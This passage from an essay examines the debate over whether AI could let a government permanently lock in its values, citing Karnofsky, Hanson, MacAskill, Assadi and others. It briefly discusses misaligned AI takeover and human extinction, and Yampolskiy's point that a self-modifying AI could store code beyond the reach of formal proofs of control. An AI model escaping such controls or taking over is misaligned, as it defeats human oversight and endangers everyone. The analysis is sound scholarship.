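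They are most confident about a society that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stop developing altogether. A society that lasted trillions of years would need space travel and could meet aliens, which they consider the most likely thing to disrupt a locked-in society. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They are more confident in the weaker claim that the probability of this being possible is at least 20%.

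Robin Hanson is more sceptical. His *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) responds to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which argues that people could use AGI to extend their values indefinitely by creating AI agents that share their goals, writing the goals into an AI directly, or uploading themselves. Hanson objects that a long life does not make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal, as do those of individual people. Software can also last indefinitely, but it "consistently rots".

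Resets partly answer Hanson's objection about rot, because software, unlike a firm, can be restored to a tested copy. But old software usually fails because the machines and programs around it have changed, and restoring an older version makes the mismatch worse. A ruler can avoid this problem by also stopping the surroundings from changing, which is the case where Finnveden and colleagues are most confident. Hanson's objection matters more the more the society keeps exploring and inventing.

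*Why They Disagree* (2025) describes a broader argument that computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made on a podcast. He compares permanent control of AGI to a perpetual motion machine. It would require writing the most complex software ever made without any bugs, and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more while it modified itself. Formal proofs could never fully guarantee this, partly because a self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, where the proofs don't cover them.

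This counts strongly against a guarantee of permanent control, but *AGI and Lock-in* claims only a high probability of it. The institution the paper describes relies on many systems checking one another, so it could survive some bugs. The paper also assumes roughly human-level AI, and an institution could forbid its systems to modify themselves. A failure of control would not necessarily bring back ordinary human politics. Finnveden and colleagues think that if nobody learns to align AI, the more likely result is a world ruled by misaligned AI. But if Yampolskiy is right about self-modification, that AI might not be able to keep its own goals fixed either.

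### Whether every society locks in eventually

Even if lock-in is possible, a society might choose not to use it. Karnofsky replies that over a long enough time, such a society will keep getting chances to change its mind, and a few years under a government that favours lock-in could make it permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the same point using probability. If a society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it should eventually end up in one.

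The word "fixed" is essential. In the table, the risk of lock-in starts at 1% in the first century and then follows one of three invented paths.

| Risk in later centuries | Chance of lock-in within 100 centuries | Within a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| stays at 1% | 63% | practically certain |
| falls to a half, a third, a quarter of 1%, and so on | 5% | 15% |
| halves every century | 2% | 2% |

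Repeated chances make lock-in inevitable only if the risks of all future centuries add up to infinity. On the middle path the total does grow without limit, but so slowly that lock-in would still be far from certain after a billion years.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that if forms of lock-in that now look fairly likely ever became permanently very unlikely, society would already have stabilised itself to some degree, because something would have to keep the risk down. In his 2022 book, MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox": people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. But the argument partly changes the subject, because a society whose only permanent rule was a ban on permanent rulers and ideologies could keep changing both, which is most of what Karnofsky means by dynamism.

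Published estimates leave open which path is realistic. An 80,000 Hours article on stable totalitarianism puts the chance that it arises over roughly the next century below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The article also quotes Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, which is about 0.5% per century if spread evenly. Both figures cover only one kind of lock-in, and neither shows whether the risk would hold steady after that.

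Digital people could also live much faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, they would experience 100 centuries in ten years. If the risk of lock-in stayed at 1% for each of those centuries, lock-in would be 63% likely within the decade.

Karnofsky's argument also assumes that no society ever escapes lock-in. If 1% of open societies became locked in each century and 1% of locked-in societies reopened, a society would be locked in only half the time in the long run. Formation Research agrees that error correction could preserve values indefinitely, and proposes making escape easier by building AI systems that restart regularly or stop working after a set time. A ruler who wanted lock-in would leave these features out, so other people would have to impose them first.

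In his Forethought essay, MacAskill argues that a ruler could start working toward permanent control without any of the technology it requires. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects the variance in how valuable the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

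Doubling the period each time would not be enough by itself, because a regime would still have to survive about 27 periods to last a billion years. With a 95% chance of surviving each period, it would have only a 25% chance of surviving them all. Even with a 99% chance each time, the overall chance would be about 76%.

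## Competition between societies, and what survives without lock-in

A government could remove all five internal causes of change and still lose a war. Karnofsky thinks technology is less likely to remove this sixth cause, attack from outside, than any of the other five. Better surveillance or a cure for ageing would give rulers more control over their own territory, but technology would also give their rivals better weapons. Governments of digital people could still attack one another. Even in peacetime they would negotiate under that threat, and a ruler might have to keep changing society to keep up with rivals.

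### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson had made this point in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, published on his blog, Overcoming Bias, on 27 July 2021, the same day as Karnofsky's essay on digital people. He starts from the claim that a government falls when enough of the local military power coordinates against it. A totalitarian government therefore has to stop people from finding out who else would join a rebellion. It can control the schools and the news, plant spies among the population, and watch its own officials even more closely.

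All of this takes a lot of resources, so rivals that don't do it may outcompete a society that does. Hanson thinks many totalitarian governments have already failed this way. Contact with foreigners also lets people escape, plot with outsiders or learn that life is better elsewhere.

Hanson doubts that digital minds would make much difference here. Whoever ran the computers could read people's surface thoughts, but that adds little to hearing everything they say and controlling what they learn. Rebels could talk indirectly, and some enforcers would be lazy, corrupt or rebels themselves.

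Hanson mainly criticises the idea of a virtual world that resets itself. He says Karnofsky seems to picture an afterlife whose inhabitants have nothing to do with keeping the computers running. Hanson expects digital people to do nearly all the work, including building, powering and cooling the computers, and most of them to work most of the time just to survive. A ruler could easily keep the colour of these workers' virtual wallpaper from changing, but restoring workers from generations ago would fill the economy with people trained for jobs that no longer exist. Hanson also expects digital workers to become inflexible and retire, so new workers would keep replacing old ones even if nobody died.

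A small disadvantage matters a great deal if it slows growth. If two societies start at the same size and grow at 5% and 4% a year, the faster one is about 2.6 times as large after one century and nearly 18 times as large after three. The gap stops widening when both reach physical limits, but by then the faster society may own most of the resources.

Hanson says he worries about two exceptions. A world government has no outside competitors, and an isolated society can ignore its competitors if defence takes far fewer resources than attack. He also thinks digital people would make a world government more likely, because most of them would live crowded into one or a few big cities.

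Karnofsky relied on these exceptions in his reply in the comments under Hanson's post. He said he would worry about lock-in far more than he does with today's technology if there were a world government, or a few closely coordinated ones, and space settlements could easily repel incoming probes. He added that the full reset was an extreme case. Software could reset people's minds but keep the results of their research, so less would be lost.

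The restored workers would still have a lot to learn. If retraining takes a year, a reset every 50 years uses up 2% of their working time, but a reset every two years uses up half. A regime unpopular enough to need frequent resets would be the least able to bear that loss. The two men agree, though, that lock-in becomes a serious danger once competition ends, so the overall risk depends heavily on how likely competition is to end.

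### How competition could end

Karnofsky suggests that whoever develops PASTA first might pull so far ahead that nobody could challenge them. A lead of a few months could amount to several centuries of scientific and technological progress. There is no sign of intelligent life beyond Earth, so if one power won here, there might be nobody left to attack it.

To make 300 years of progress in three months, science would have to run 1,200 times as fast as before. If 1% of research stayed at human speed, Amdahl's law would cap the speed-up at 100 times, and three months would produce at most 25 years of progress. Karnofsky's two weak points are therefore connected, because a bottleneck in research would also make it harder for one power to win outright.

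In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi considers how uneven growth might allow one country to conquer the world. The Industrial Revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take the United States or China from 15% to, say, 95%. That looks too high, since the same relative growth would take a country from 15% to about 76%. To reach 95%, its output relative to the rest of the world's would have to rise more than a hundredfold. Several countries might also accelerate at nearly the same time, and nuclear weapons can protect a much poorer country. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

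*AGI and Lock-in* does not resolve this problem, because it assumes an institution that already has, at least temporarily, uncontested economic and military dominance. Such an institution could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else's. It could then watch everyone closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, founding a comparable rival or leaving to settle space. This explains how an institution could keep its dominance, but gives no reason to expect one to gain it. Finnveden and colleagues say they are arguing mostly about feasibility, not likelihood, though they think less dominance or less deliberate effort might be enough in practice.

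Karnofsky's second possibility is that the major powers, fearing a single winner, divide the galaxy and promise never to enter each other's territory. This assumes that the promise would bind them, and Assadi gives an example of why it might not. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by splitting the disputed resources 60–40, but the larger share would make the stronger country even stronger, and it could then demand more.

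Countries could pay large deposits that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. But each side would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the robots. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear inspection software that looked innocent but secretly cheated. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it never had.

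People sometimes keep agreements without a government to enforce them. In the 1970s, Assadi notes, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey started drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along by one spot each day, and they policed the system themselves. But a fisher can easily see a boat in the wrong place. If a power broke a treaty 1,000 light-years away, its victims couldn't find out for a thousand years. The signatories' own politics would also have to stay the same, since a new government might reject what the old one signed. Lock-in within societies and peace between them would help sustain each other, but somebody would first have to achieve one without the other.

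Third, space settlements may prove easier to defend than to attack. A society could then survive despite the disadvantages Hanson describes. Suppose an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, and the defending society loses 30% of its strength to surveillance and resets. A rival would still have to be 2.1 times its size to defeat it.

This advantage would have to last for billions of years, against weapons not yet invented. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, hunter-gatherers whose isolation protected their way of life until ocean navigation improved and farming societies could reach them. The expansion of the universe will eventually put groups of galaxies beyond each other's reach, but that will take tens of billions of years and will not separate settlements within our own galaxy. A regime would also have to get into space before its rivals defeated it on Earth.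 It might do this by competing as hard as everyone else at first and imposing its chosen way of life only once its settlements were safe.

Karnofsky also allows for mixed cases, such as one in which attacks remain possible but governments avoid them for fear of starting a wider war. Nuclear deterrence already works roughly like this, but it has lasted for less than a century.

### Three long-run futures

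Karnofsky divides possible futures into three categories. In "full discretionary lock-in", essentially every source of change disappears, and a government or coalition locks in whatever it chooses. In "predictable competitive dynamics", governments control everything except one another. In "true dynamism", the future stays open, perhaps because people deliberately acted to prevent the other two outcomes and preserve some diversity and even randomness.

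Karnofsky calls the competitive future predictable because competition rewards the same traits whoever wins. If ambitious, hard-working and aggressive digital people keep taking territory from the rest, people like them will eventually fill most of the galaxy, and they may do little except strive for resources. In Hanson's version, the population grows until everyone has to work almost constantly to survive.

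Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming probably spread this way. The same land could feed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers tended to win fights over it, even though early farmers were sicker and worse nourished. An observer who understood this could have predicted a world of farmers without knowing which tribes or gods would prevail.

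Modern countries keep many habits that seem to make them less competitive, such as regulating nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels. Assadi replies that technology has changed too fast for competition to eliminate them. If invention slows down, the practices that help a society compete could stay the same indefinitely, and competition would have time to spread them everywhere. Assadi defines the result only as unchosen, so it need not be bad. But in an extreme case Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, digital minds stop being conscious because consciousness does not help them compete.

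*AGI and Lock-in* mentions that competition might matter less if developers can give an AI any goal without making it worse at its work, because competition would then mostly stop favouring some values over others. A society devoted to a religion could keep up with one devoted to growth as long as it invested just as much, so it would be easier to predict how hard everyone worked than which goals they pursued.

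According to Assadi, a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent an evolutionary future. These closely match Karnofsky's three ways for military competition to end, so the conditions that would let humanity choose its future would also let a government lock in a terrible one. If competition takes over whenever all three are missing, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least

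P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

With even odds at each step, this comes to 12.5%. To get it below 1% with equal confidence at each step, someone would have to be more than 78% sure that each protection would work even if the earlier ones had failed. The formula applies only if humanity first avoids extinction and an AI takeover.

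### Whether this century would settle the matter

Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that all three futures are equally likely and that events this century determine which one comes about. He argues that even if the truly dynamic future comes about and later events are enormously interesting, the most important development of all time might still be the one that kept the future open, because either of the other outcomes could have shaped the whole galaxy.

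A dynamic future could reopen the choice. A society that stays free this century might lock itself in a thousand years later, and that later century would have a better claim to being the most important. Suppose every century carries a 10% risk of leaving the dynamic state for good. Our century would then be more likely than any other single century to be the one when this happens, but there would still be a 90% chance that it happened later. Avoiding lock-in now would extend the dynamic state by about ten centuries on average, a tiny part of a billion years. Permanent safeguards for dynamism would make the choice final, but they would themselves be a kind of lock-in, which is MacAskill's lock-in paradox.

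A later choice may be narrower. Assadi points out that competition can change what people want, so anyone who stops it later will choose with values it has already altered. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of independent groups that set out to settle space in different directions, after which global coordination might become permanently impossible. Each settlement could still change, but humanity could no longer make decisions as a whole.

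### The argument without lock-in

If lock-in is impossible, Karnofsky thinks the transition away from a world run by humans would still happen, but billions of years of unpredictable developments would follow it. This century would still be, as he puts it in *The Most Important Century*, "our last chance to shape how that transition happens".

The value of this chance depends on how long its effects last. Karnofsky discounts the influence of earlier centuries because it was too chaotic to predict. If the world after the transition is equally chaotic, our influence may fade in the same way, and the stakes would mainly be what happens to those who live during the transition or soon after it.

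A later change of government could not reverse human extinction caused by misaligned AI. *AGI and Lock-in* counts extinction as a form of lock-in, but Karnofsky's definition is narrower, so his argument "without lock-in" still includes at least one irreversible outcome.

Karnofsky considers lock-in the less important weak point because he cares more about whether the series draws attention to a drastically underrated issue than about whether its title is true. He thinks people who discussed the consequences of advanced AI rarely dealt with a transition of this kind, and that they should do so whether or not lock-in is possible. The doubt about full automation is more damaging because it calls into question whether the transition would happen at all. He is "far from confident" in his thinking about lock-in.

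### The word "most"

If so much survives without lock-in, a more modest claim might be enough. In an online discussion of Karnofsky's essay of 17 August 2021, one reader asked him to separate the claim that AI will be extremely important from the claim that this is the most important century. The reader argued that several more revolutions of the same size might follow before a galactic civilization became stable. The number of such revolutions could change the odds that this century is the most important by a factor of ten or more, but it would hardly affect what people should do now. The reader also worried that claims about the far future would make the whole argument easier to dismiss.

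Another participant replied that AI did not have to be the biggest revolution. It might speed up history so much that a large share of the later revolutions happened in the same century. Karnofsky made a similar point. He accepted that the literal claim was substantially less likely than transformative AI itself, but he thought "extraordinarily important century" did not convey how strong his claim was. The first reader still saw a large gap between the two phrases, partly because they thought lock-in this century was less likely than Karnofsky did. They proposed comparing amounts of change instead, for example by predicting more change this century than in all the time since farming began. Karnofsky answered that he wanted to include lock-in without making his whole case depend on it.

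*Why this isn't the most important century* calls Karnofsky's tagline ambiguous and, if he means it literally, very pessimistic, unless he can explain why progress has to stop or why nothing wilder could follow. Another critic complained that Karnofsky never defines importance in a way that lets us compare two centuries. Whether ours matters more than the eighteenth, when the Industrial Revolution began, could depend on how much changes, how many lives the changes affect, or how far people can deliberately influence the result. Historians could at least try to measure the amount of change. Karnofsky's first meaning is mainly about influence and his second mainly about permanence, but he gives no scale for either.

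This criticism weakens the title more than the forecasts behind it. By 2100, people should be able to tell whether AI has taken over the work of scientists, and probably whether humans still run the world, but they will not be able to tell whether some later century will matter more.
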